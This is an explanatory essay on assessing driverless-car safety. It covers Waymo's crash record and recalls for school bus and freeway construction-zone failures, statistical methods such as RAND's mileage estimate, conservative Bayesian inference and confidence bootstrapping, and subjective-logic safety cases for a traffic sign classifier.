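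Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to reach a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone, because they are so rare. It includes them in the category "serious injury or worse", but a 95% reduction in that category does not mean 95% fewer deaths. Waymo had three crashes in this category, where human drivers would be expected to have 58. If, hypothetically, three crashes in each group were fatal, the two rates of fatal crashes would be equal. Waymo also has indirect evidence from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its ADS avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

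### School buses and freeway closures

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA, that it had identified the event through field monitoring. The software defect was present from the 20 August release until the 5 November release.

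Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received new software by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses. The Austin school district complained, in a letter quoted by Government Technology, that during one of them a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later began investigating similar incidents, including one in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had finished updating the recalled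 vehicles. The timing is a reason to doubt the remedy, but it does not prove that the update failed, since the incident may have had a different cause.

Events followed a similar course with freeway construction zones. On 12 June 2026 Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall because its software might let cars enter and drive in these zones. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists 3,871 potentially affected units. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

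On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban applies to the company's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, despite corrective actions and restrictions already in place (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets to evaluate its performance. The ban was Waymo's second halt on California freeways that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

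### How a strong total can hide a false subclaim

A crash total combines many kinds of situation, and rare ones contribute little to it. Suppose a driverless car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, passes it illegally one time in 20, and injures someone in one of every 5,000 illegal passes. In 270 million miles, the fleet would make 1,350 illegal passes and cause 0.27 injury crashes on average. (These figures are invented.) The subclaim that the ADS stops for school buses would be false, but nobody could detect this from a total of 183 injury crashes.

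By Bayes' theorem, the total of 183 injury crashes should barely change an assessor's confidence in the subclaim that the cars stop, because a fleet that always stopped would be almost as likely to have that total as one that failed to stop one time in 20. Conversely, even 1,350 illegal passes would not show that the fleet injures more people than human drivers do. An assessor needs crashes and miles to estimate the effect on injuries, and the number of encounters and failures to judge behaviour around school buses.

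Whether the false subclaim defeats the top claim depends on how the top claim defines safety. "Fewer injuries than human drivers" could still be true, but "no unreasonable risk" might not be, because a regulator or a court may find a known danger to children unreasonable even if it adds little to the total harm. Burton's example of construction workers raises the same problem, since their deaths would hardly change an average.

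Waymo restricts its crash comparison to surface streets because it has driven only limited miles on freeways, so the 82% reduction does not address the DMV's concern. The lack of collisions on Route 101 is not very reassuring either. If one in three entries into a closure led to a collision, there would still be about a 30% chance of no collisions in three independent entries.

Waymo also pools miles from successive software releases, because smaller samples would give less certain results. This is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of its cars so far. But a particular release introduced the school bus defect, and miles driven by older software without it provide little evidence about that defect. An assessor who uses the record to predict how safe the next release will be has to assume that Waymo has not made anything important worse.

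The failures are more direct evidence about Waymo's assessment than about its crash rate. Stopping for school buses falls under the rules of the road, one of the twelve criteria. If the company followed its published procedure, either its tests missed the problem in the August release or the results met the target anyway. Waymo would need better tests in the first case and a stricter target in the second, but outsiders cannot tell which applies. Field monitoring detected the event of 22 September, although the corrected release came about six weeks later.

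The return of the freeway problem after the June recall is more worrying. Waymo's argument relies on monitoring and correction to deal with problems that testing misses. When a known problem recurs after a correction, an assessor should have less confidence in that part of the argument in general, not only for construction zones.

Waymo uses its readiness review and safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough. It does not treat its crash record as proof of this, but uses the record afterwards to check its predictions. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues acknowledged that aggregate measures can miss poor performance in individual scenarios.

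### Criticism of self-assessment and Waymo's reply

Waymo's employees choose the criteria, set the targets, write the safety case and approve the release. Favarò and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson when discussing the worry that people who write safety cases collect only the evidence that favours their conclusion. Their answer is to separate roles. Safety experts who did not develop the evaluation methods write the case, the owners of the methods check that it describes them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should catch some mistakes, but all of these people work for Waymo. Waymo also presents publication as a safeguard, but it has published the structure of its case and its criteria, not the full arguments and evidence.

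The crash record is easier to check because operators must report crashes to NHTSA, Waymo provides its data for download, and the methods behind the comparison have been peer reviewed. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its own study, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, as TechSpot reported in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objected that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Waymo features the institute among its safety research partners, though this does not make the result wrong.

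In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen criticize the use of totals more broadly, adding legal, regulatory and ethical questions to the engineering ones. Favarò and colleagues (2025) cite a version of this work and call the choice between totals and conduct in single events a false one, because Waymo's review uses both. This is a good answer as far as the review's design is concerned.

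Waymo's public presentation is less balanced. According to Campus Safety, when chief safety officer Mauricio Peña announced the school bus recall, he first pointed to "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians" and then conceded that the cars' behaviour should be better. The Safety Impact page breaks crashes down by city and type but has no comparable figures for traffic rules. If Waymo published, for each release, how many stopped school buses and closed lanes its cars met and how often they failed to respond correctly, outsiders could judge those subclaims without inferring anything from crashes.

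## How much confidence failure-free miles can give

Waymo's crash record comes from cars already carrying passengers. Before a launch, a developer has far fewer miles, and at best none of them ended in a fatal crash. Statisticians can convert that record into a figure for confidence in the car's safety. The figure depends on how closely those miles resemble future ones, and usually also on what the assessor believed before any miles were driven.

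### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2013 the fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far an ADS would have to drive to show that it is at least as safe. Let p be the human rate per mile, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and assume that every mile carries the same chance of a fatality, whatever happened on the miles before. An ADS exactly as dangerous as human drivers then completes n miles without a fatality with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the run must be so long that such an ADS would complete it only 5% of the time:

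(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. When RAND's report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, as Paddock told Automotive Fleet. Waymo's cars had covered almost 275 million miles without a driver by June 2026, but under a long series of software releases. The 275 million miles must also be free of fatalities. If any occur, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% below the human one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

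In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead. About a million miles would then be enough for 95% confidence that an ADS crashes no more often than human drivers, and 100 cars could drive that far in a year. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. This holds only if an ADS crashes in much the same ways and at much the same speeds as people do. It also leaves out pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect.

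RAND's 95% is a classical confidence level, not a degree of belief. After a failure-free run, the probability that the ADS is worse than p still depends on how probable that was before the run.

### A prior with two points

A Bayesian assessor would normally start with a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible fatality rate, but hardly anyone can justify one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) instead uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and CBI gives the lowest posterior confidence compatible with those beliefs.

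In this case the assessor needs two beliefs. One is a confidence θ, before road testing, that the fatality rate is no higher than ε, an engineering goal the developer has set well below p. The other is that the rate cannot be below some floor, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. In the paper's main example, ε is a hundredth of the human rate and the floor is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

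Infinitely many priors fit these statements. For a run without fatalities, the worst of them has only two points:

- The share θ of belief at or below ε supports the claim that the rate is at most p. It helps least if all of it sits exactly at ε, because a clean run is less likely there than at any lower rate.
- The share 1 − θ lies somewhere above ε. Any of it between ε and p would still support the claim, so the worst prior has none there. Beyond p it does most damage immediately above p, where a clean run is most likely.

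Zhao and colleagues prove this by replacing an arbitrary prior with one that has three points and the same posterior, and then showing that emptying the middle point always lowers confidence. With only two possible rates left, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For a posterior confidence of 95%, the number of miles is very nearly

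n = ln[0.95(1 − θ) / (0.05θ)] / (p − ε)

With θ = 0.9, the numerator is ln(2.11) = 0.747 and the denominator is 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, so n is about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. In the table below, the results for 10% and 90% are from Zhao and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the ADS is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
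|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

Under CBI, an assessor who starts with 10% confidence in the ADS needs more miles than RAND, even though RAND's method includes no favourable belief. RAND's figure is within one mile of what a Bayesian would get from a uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 fatality per mile as equally plausible. That prior implies only a 1 in 92 million chance that the ADS matches human drivers, but nearly all of the doubt concerns absurdly dangerous vehicles, which a short drive rules out. CBI places the doubt just above p, where only a very long drive can remove it.

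The required mileage also rises as the goal gets closer to the claim. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the ADS is twice as safe as human drivers, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to 137 million. If the goal is 10% below the human rate, it rises to 685 million. No number of miles can support a claim of a rate below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about how the rate is distributed there. Less demanding uses require far fewer miles. A farm vehicle that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, with a goal of once in 10,000, needs about 830 failure-free miles at 90% prior confidence, compared with about 3,000 by RAND's method.

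The worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it leads to unjustified optimism. For example, the doubtful 10% raises the average fatality rate, which determines the expected number of deaths, the most when it sits at a rate far above p but still low enough to be plausible after the test. By the paper's formula for this case, fewer than 4 million failure-free miles bring the worst-case average below the human rate. But in that worst case there is still an almost 4% chance that the ADS is about 26 times as dangerous as human drivers. Whoever approves the ADS has to decide whether a good average makes up for that risk.

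### After a fatality

When k fatalities have occurred in n miles, the posterior has the same form, but each term now includes the probability of the fatalities:

θ x₁^k (1 − x₁)^(n−k) / [θ x₁^k (1 − x₁)^(n−k) + (1 − θ) x₃^k (1 − x₃)^(n−k)]

Here x₁ is the fatality rate at which placing the belief in the goal leaves the least confidence after testing, and x₃ is the corresponding rate for the doubt. After a fatality early in testing, x₁ moves from ε down to the lower bound of 10⁻¹⁵, because an ADS with a rate that low would almost never have killed anyone.

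If the fatality comes right after the 69 million clean miles, the assessor's confidence falls from 95% to less than 2 in a million. A developer that attributed the death to bad luck and asked to continue testing would need to reach about 1.56 billion miles in total, without a second fatality, to restore that confidence to 95%.

Much of the severity comes from the floor. An assessor who could justify a floor of 10⁻¹¹, perhaps from statistics on tyre and brake failures, would need about 710 million miles instead. The severity grows with the number of deaths. After 43 fatalities, CBI requires 79 billion miles to support a rate 20% better than the human one, whereas a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference on grounds of public safety. But the difference depends on allowing that a good ADS might practically never kill anyone, which few assessors would believe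 of a vehicle in traffic. Assessors would find it easier to say a little more about what good systems are like than to drive the extra miles.

### When miles are not independent

All of these calculations assume that whether the vehicle fails on one mile is independent of what happens on the others. Real miles share roads, weather and software flaws, so failures may cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor express doubt about independence by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If this probability is higher than the overall failure rate, failures tend to cluster.

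Their vehicle example has nearly the same target, goal and floor as before. Confidence rises with the number of clean miles at first, but eventually falls. Even an ADS that meets its goal would eventually have a fatality, so an extremely long clean run is unlikely for it, but not for an ADS whose failures all come in one long burst that has yet to begin. Each further clean mile therefore makes it more probable that the ADS is of the second kind. Confidence does not fall like this if the system may be completely free of faults, which is plausible for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant but not for an ADS.

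Even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken the claim that failure-free tests support. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who assumes independence can claim, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt because failures might cluster, the best claim at the same confidence is 1 in 10. A few isolated failures can help, because they rule out the possibility that all failures come in a single long burst. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after many more tests.

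A perfect cluster is an extreme case, but a test fleet that has driven only in summer has a similar problem, and so does a log that fails to record some incidents. Winter miles would help with the seasonal gap and an audit of the log would help with the missing incidents, but more summer miles would help with neither.

Such doubts belong in the safety case alongside the statistical result. In their safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) attach the statistical confidence to the claim itself and treat each assumption that may be wrong as a defeater that adds doubt. They say that how to calculate the total is still a research topic.

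### What an update does to old miles

Developers change their software far more often than once every 69 million miles, and any release can introduce a new defect, as Waymo's school bus failures showed. Discarding all the old miles after every update would be cautious but would leave most developers with almost no evidence.

As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues have the assessor state a confidence φ that the new version's fatality rate is no higher than the old one's. CBI again finds the worst prior, now over pairs of rates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million failure-free miles, with the same 90% prior confidence that it meets its goal. If the assessor is certain that the update did not raise the fatality rate, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. At 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million failure-free miles. At 80%, it needs between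 170 and 180 million, far more than the old version needed with no earlier version's miles to count.

An assessor who disregards the old version and starts again cannot assume that 69 million miles will be enough for the new one. The old version needed only that many because there was already 90% confidence (θ) that it met its goal, and nobody has established that for the new version. The assessor has only 80% confidence (φ) that the new version is no worse than the old one. If φ were 1 − θ (here 10%) or less, the method would give no confidence in the new version at all.

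Too many failure-free miles with the old software can even lower confidence in the new version. In the worst case, the remaining doubt is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just over the limit. A very long failure-free run with the old version makes this combination more credible because it suggests that the first part is true, and only miles driven with the new version can make the combination less credible.

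The same calculation applies when an unchanged ADS moves to another city. In both situations the result depends on φ, and a developer can support a high value with regression tests, simulation before each release or limits on how the software is retrained. This work is worthwhile because raising φ from 80% to 99% reduces the driving needed by more than 150 million miles.

### Why falling disengagement rates don't prove safety

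During supervised testing, the human driver takes over when the ADS fails or seems about to. These disengagements are much more frequent than crashes and tend to become rarer as the software improves, but that trend may not hold for the latest version. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted statistical growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data, then checked the forecasts against later data and corrected them. The corrected forecasts are useful for planning tests.

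In the 2020 paper, the team argues against using such forecasts in a safety claim. A disengagement depends on the driver as well as on the ADS. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and sometimes neither the driver nor the ADS notices a danger that passes without consequences. As the ADS improves, drivers may come to trust it and pay less attention, so the disengagement rate can fall partly because they miss more dangers. A developer that wants a better figure can also reduce disengagements without making the vehicle safer.

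Even with a perfect measure, a downward trend over many versions would not show that the latest update was an improvement, and a forecast cannot reflect a new defect until the defect causes a failure. Zhao and colleagues see supplying the prior for CBI as the one legitimate use of these models. The developer would first have to remove spurious disengagements from the logs and add the dangerous situations that nobody noticed. It would also have to show that the model's predictions at 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time, which few people have tested.

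### Confidence bootstrapping

Nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁸ before launch, so Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, instead calculate the chance that a fleet will have no mishap over a limited future period. A mishap is whatever event the assessor wants to avoid, such as a serious accident caused by the ADS. If the chance is high enough, the fleet may operate for that period, and each trip without a mishap then justifies more trips. They call this "confidence bootstrapping".

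In the simplest version the assessor has a prior confidence P₀ that the ADS contains no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does contain one, each trip has an unknown mishap probability q. After T trips without a mishap, the chance that the next F trips will also be free of mishaps is at least the smallest value, over all q, of

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(T+F)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^T]

This is lowest when q is high enough that the ADS is likely to fail soon, but low enough that it could plausibly have avoided failure so far. For P₀ = 0.92 and a future period five times as long as the past one, the lowest value is 95%. A faulty ADS with that q would have had about a 70% chance of completing the past period without failure, and would have only about a one in six chance of completing the next.

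When there are many trips, the result depends only on P₀ and the ratio of future to past operation. Bishop and colleagues call the longest future period that meets the required confidence the "confidence horizon". If the horizon is five times past operation, a fleet of constant size can run for five more years after one year without a mishap. A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so a horizon of k times the past number of trips lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times the past calendar time. With k = 5, one year without a mishap supports about 1.45 more years of operation.

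| Future trips as a multiple of past trips | Future time as a multiple of past time, if the fleet grows steadily | P₀ for 90% confidence | P₀ for 95% confidence | P₀ for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

For long horizons, the prior has to be almost as high as the confidence it is meant to support, so failure-free driving adds little. Bootstrapping is most useful over short horizons. An assessor who is only 50% confident beforehand can still be 95% confident that the vehicle will drive another fifth of the distance already covered without failure.

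In one example, a developer runs five vehicles for two years in a controlled environment, such as a mine, and then adds ten a month, at which point the horizon drops to about 10 months. If the developer instead adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. Waymo's Safety Board could choose its mileage caps this way.

Nobody can credibly claim a high probability that a vehicle on public roads has no faults. Bishop and colleagues instead use a claim that the mishap rate is very low, which gives almost the same result while the fleet is small. In their example, an assessor has 80% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap. Future operation may then be three times past operation. If one test vehicle drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, past operation totals 13 vehicle-months.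 The fleet may then drive another 39 vehicle-months, which takes nine vehicles 4.3 months. At 10,000 km per vehicle per month, treating the very low rate as zero remains a good approximation for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

In this model, a single mishap removes all confidence, because it disproves the belief that there are no faults. Bishop and colleagues find this reasonable in the early days, when a serious accident should alarm everyone. It makes no sense for a large fleet, in which even an acceptably safe ADS will eventually have an accident. The method also requires that neither the ADS nor its surroundings get worse. This is easier to ensure in a mine than on public roads, where updates are frequent.

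### What a coarse log hides

Many ADSs include a monitor that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes, for instance by braking. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a miss). Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use such a monitor to study what an assessor loses when the log records failures but not their type.

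The invented log covers 50,000 decisions by one software version in one set of conditions, for example at urban intersections with traffic lights, by day and on dry roads. It contains two false alarms, two misses and 49,996 correct decisions. When the monitor allows a movement, analysts can usually tell from later data whether that was right. Braking decisions take more effort to classify, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A developer might save money by recording only the total of four failures.

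Each decision has probability P of a false alarm and Q of a miss. The detailed log has probability P²Q²(1 − P − Q)^49,996, and the coarse log has probability proportional to (P + Q)⁴(1 − P − Q)^49,996. The claim is about the total, P + Q, so the coarse log seems to contain everything the assessor needs.

The 50,000 decisions only illustrate what the data look like. Salako and Muhammad base their results on the numbers from the fatality example, with 90% prior confidence that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a required posterior confidence of 95%. If no failure occurs, the type makes no difference, and the same formula as before gives the number of decisions needed. After one failure, the results differ by type.

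| What the assessor can rule out beforehand | After one failure of unknown type | After one failure of known type |
|---|---|---|
| That the total failure probability is practically zero | Enough further correct decisions restore 95% confidence | Confidence is zero, and no number of correct decisions restores it |
| That either type has a probability of practically zero | Enough further correct decisions restore 95% confidence | They still do, but it can take about 1,000 times as many |

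The factor of 1,000 applies after about 900 billion correct decisions. At that point, a failure of known type requires about 10 trillion more. The coarse log thus gives higher confidence than the detailed one, even though both calculations use the worst prior compatible with the assessor's beliefs.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An assessor is 90% confident that a monitor is good, meaning that it fails once in a million decisions and only ever by missing a danger. A bad monitor fails once in 10,000 decisions, with misses and false alarms equally likely. The log then shows one failure in 10,000 decisions. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, confidence that the monitor is good falls to about 19%. If the failure was a miss, confidence falls to 33%. If it was a false alarm, confidence falls to zero, since a good monitor never raises one. The 19% is an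 average of 33% and zero, weighted by how likely each type of failure was, so it is too high for an assessor whose monitor raised a false alarm.

CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only for the data that go into the calculation, so the guarantee doesn't cover details that someone left out. If the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. With two failures, the possible combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. They report that Popov (2026) found a similar problem when an assessment didn't distinguish between an ADS's operating modes.

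One false alarm should not permanently reduce confidence in a monitor to zero. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out a good monitor that never raises false alarms. Salako and Muhammad suggest ruling this out with evidence about each type of failure. For example, studies of pedestrian detectors have repeatedly found both false detections and misses, even in the best systems. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by logging the type of each failure. They need this information anyway, because a bound on P + Q gives equal weight to needless braking and a missed pedestrian.

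### The objection that the prior decides

An obvious objection to these methods is that the assessor's opinion determines the answer. One assessor needs 69 million miles and another 476 million for the same claim about the same vehicle, and a developer who wants to finish sooner will prefer the first. It is also remarkable to be 90% confident, before any road test, that an ADS is a hundred times safer than human drivers, because reaching that confidence through driving would take about 21 billion miles without a fatality by RAND's method.

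Zhao and colleagues can answer that leaving out the prior does not remove the problem. The classical calculation does not give a degree of belief, and people who read its 95% as one assume a prior without noticing. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, and the assessor often chooses its shape for mathematical convenience. With few or no failures in the data, that shape can decide the result. CBI reduces the choice to a few numbers that everyone can see and dispute, and an assessor who is unsure of them can repeat the calculation with different ones.

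Those numbers can also be based on evidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, draw on the operating record of earlier, similar systems. Salako and Muhammad point to formal methods for eliciting expert judgement, which nuclear risk analysts have used where data were lacking. For an ADS, the best hope is a simple safety monitor that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means.

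This is a good answer to the objection of arbitrariness, but it does not show that an assessor would be justified in claiming 90%. CBI makes conservative assumptions about whatever the assessor leaves unspecified, but it accepts the assessor's stated beliefs as given. Bishop and colleagues consider a strong prior plausible for vehicles with simple tasks in closed environments. They note that dangers on public roads can be hard for a simple monitor to detect, and that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the ADS it supervises. Zhao and colleagues concede that more research is needed on how to support sufficiently strong priors.

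An assessor can also start from the final confidence and solve the formula for the initial confidence, which shows how much the failure-free miles added. If the goal is a fatality rate one hundredth of the human rate, 10 million miles without a fatality raise an assessor's confidence that the ADS is at least as safe as human drivers from 94.5% to 95%.

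## Attaching belief and uncertainty to claims about a traffic sign classifier

Road miles test a whole vehicle, but a safety case also needs evidence about the vehicle's parts, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians or traffic signs. For such a network, developers usually have a score from testing it on thousands of labelled images. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) asks when such a score supports a safety claim. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, some of them working with Burton, have since tried to answer that question quantitatively.

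### Four conditions on a test score

Burton and colleagues begin with a contract between the network and the rest of the vehicle. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where M is the trained network, A is what the network may assume about its input, and G is what its output must satisfy. For example, A might be that the camera works and G that the network finds every pedestrian wider than a certain number of pixels. No real network satisfies G for every input, so the developer claims instead that the probability of G, given A, is above a required level. Nobody can measure that probability over all possible inputs. The developer can only measure a score on a sample and argue that a score above some target implies the required probability.

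This argument depends on four further claims:

- The sample can expose the faults that would break the requirement.
- The sample represents the inputs the network will meet.
- The score correlates with the performance that the contract demands.
- The result extends to the whole input domain, even where unknown conditions cause failures.

An experiment with pedestrians shows how the first claim can fail. The team trained a small network, SqueezeNet, on street scenes from the CityPersons dataset and looked for feature maps (patterns of activity inside the network) that respond to the lower half of the body. The ten maps they list were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the legs were visible, and in 5% to 25% when the team masked the legs. A network that relies on legs could score well on a test set and still miss people standing behind parked cars. The experiment shows that an overall score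 doesn't reveal such a dependence, but it doesn't show how many people this network would miss, because the team chose maps that respond to legs and measured their activity rather than lost detections.

Burton and colleagues concluded that existing evaluation techniques provide evidence of only limited value for a safety case. They offered a way to argue about that value in words, without calculating it.

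### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

The Fraunhofer researchers calculate with subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed. It represents a person's view of a claim as an "opinion" with four numbers between 0 and 1:

- belief b, the support for the claim being true
- disbelief d, the support for its being false
- uncertainty u, the part that the evidence leaves open
- base rate a, the probability one would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5

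Belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) always add up to 1. To get a single probability, the assessor divides the uncertainty according to the base rate (a), so the expected value is b + a × u. With a base rate of 0.5, an assessor who knows nothing has the opinion (0, 0, 1) and an expected value of 0.5. Someone with equally strong evidence on both sides might have (0.5, 0.5, 0), which also has an expected value of 0.5, so an ordinary probability would not distinguish the two opinions.

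Test counts translate directly into an opinion. Add a constant W to the r successes and s failures, and call the total N. Each part of the opinion is then a share of N:

b = r/N, d = s/N, u = W/N

W is usually 2 and determines how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. Its parameters are r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. With no tests and a base rate of 0.5, the curve is flat, and it narrows as tests accumulate. The table compares two invented tests that both have a 98% success rate.

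| Test result | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 of 50 | 0.942 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.962 | 0.896 to 0.995 |
| 4,900 of 5,000 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.980 | 0.976 to 0.984 |

Up to this point, subjective logic gives the same curves as ordinary Bayesian statistics with a uniform prior. It adds operators that combine opinions directly, including opinions based on judgement rather than counts.

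### The safety contract for construction signs

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, apply the method to a highway pilot, a function that drives on the highway but has to return control to the driver at construction sites. It therefore must not miss construction signs. The team trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on a German collection of traffic sign images. It recognised 500 construction signs and missed 10, a recall of 98%. (Recall is the share of the signs present that the network finds.)

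The top claim rests on the assumptions and two subclaims. The sufficiency claim is that the function meets its requirement when the assumptions hold. The resilience claim in this example is that if they don't hold, other measures detect the problem and switch the function off.

| Element | Content | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | Lower bound | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sn1, evidence | 500 signs recognised, 10 missed | 0.977, 0.020, 0.004 | 0.964 | Measured |
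| G2, sufficiency | The network classifies each construction sign correctly | 0.977, 0.020, 0.004 | 0.964 | Copied from Sn1 |
| G3, resilience | Measures in operation detect violated assumptions and deactivate the function | 0, 0, 1 | 0.025 | No information |
| A1, assumptions | The camera works normally, in the specified weather | 0.874, 0.051, 0.075 | 0.78 | Judged |
| G1, top claim | The function misses no construction signs | 0.890, 0.018, 0.092 | 0.896 | Calculated |

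The lower bound is the bottom of the 95% interval of the Beta distribution. The team had no data for A1, so they used a published scale to convert the phrase "very likely true with high confidence" to numbers.

The operator that produces G1 is called deduction, and it extends a familiar rule of probability:

P(G1) = P(A1) × P(G1 given A1) + P(not A1) × P(G1 given not-A1)

In this example, the operator amounts to a weighted average of the opinions on G2 and G3. The weight of G2 is the expected value of A1, 0.874 + 0.5 × 0.075 ≈ 0.911, and G3 has the remaining 0.089. Belief in G1 is 0.911 × 0.977 = 0.890, and uncertainty is 0.911 × 0.004 + 0.089 × 1, or about 0.092.

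Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the camera and the lack of information about G3. Even with unlimited test images and almost no misses, the uncertainty about G1 would be about 0.09. A developer who wants a stronger conclusion should therefore collect evidence about the camera or build a monitor that detects when conditions are outside the specification. Very small changes to the inputs would not affect this recommendation.

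### When trust in the assumptions falls

Herd and colleagues report an expected value of 98% for G1, the same as the measured recall, although they gave A1 only 91% and had no evidence about what would happen if it failed. The base rate explains why the two figures match. The published figures fit a base rate of about 0.98 for G1, which the operator derives from the two subclaims. Since G3 is empty, G2 alone determines this base rate. Using it to fill the gap in the evidence amounts to assuming that the network performs as well with a faulty camera as with a working one.

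The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of trust in A1, with a base rate of 0.98 and with the neutral 0.5. Only the entries for trust of 0.91 and a base rate of 0.98 are in the paper.

| Trust in A1 | Uncertainty about G1 | Expected value, base rate 0.98 | Lower bound, base rate 0.98 | Expected value, base rate 0.5 | Lower bound, base rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
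| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

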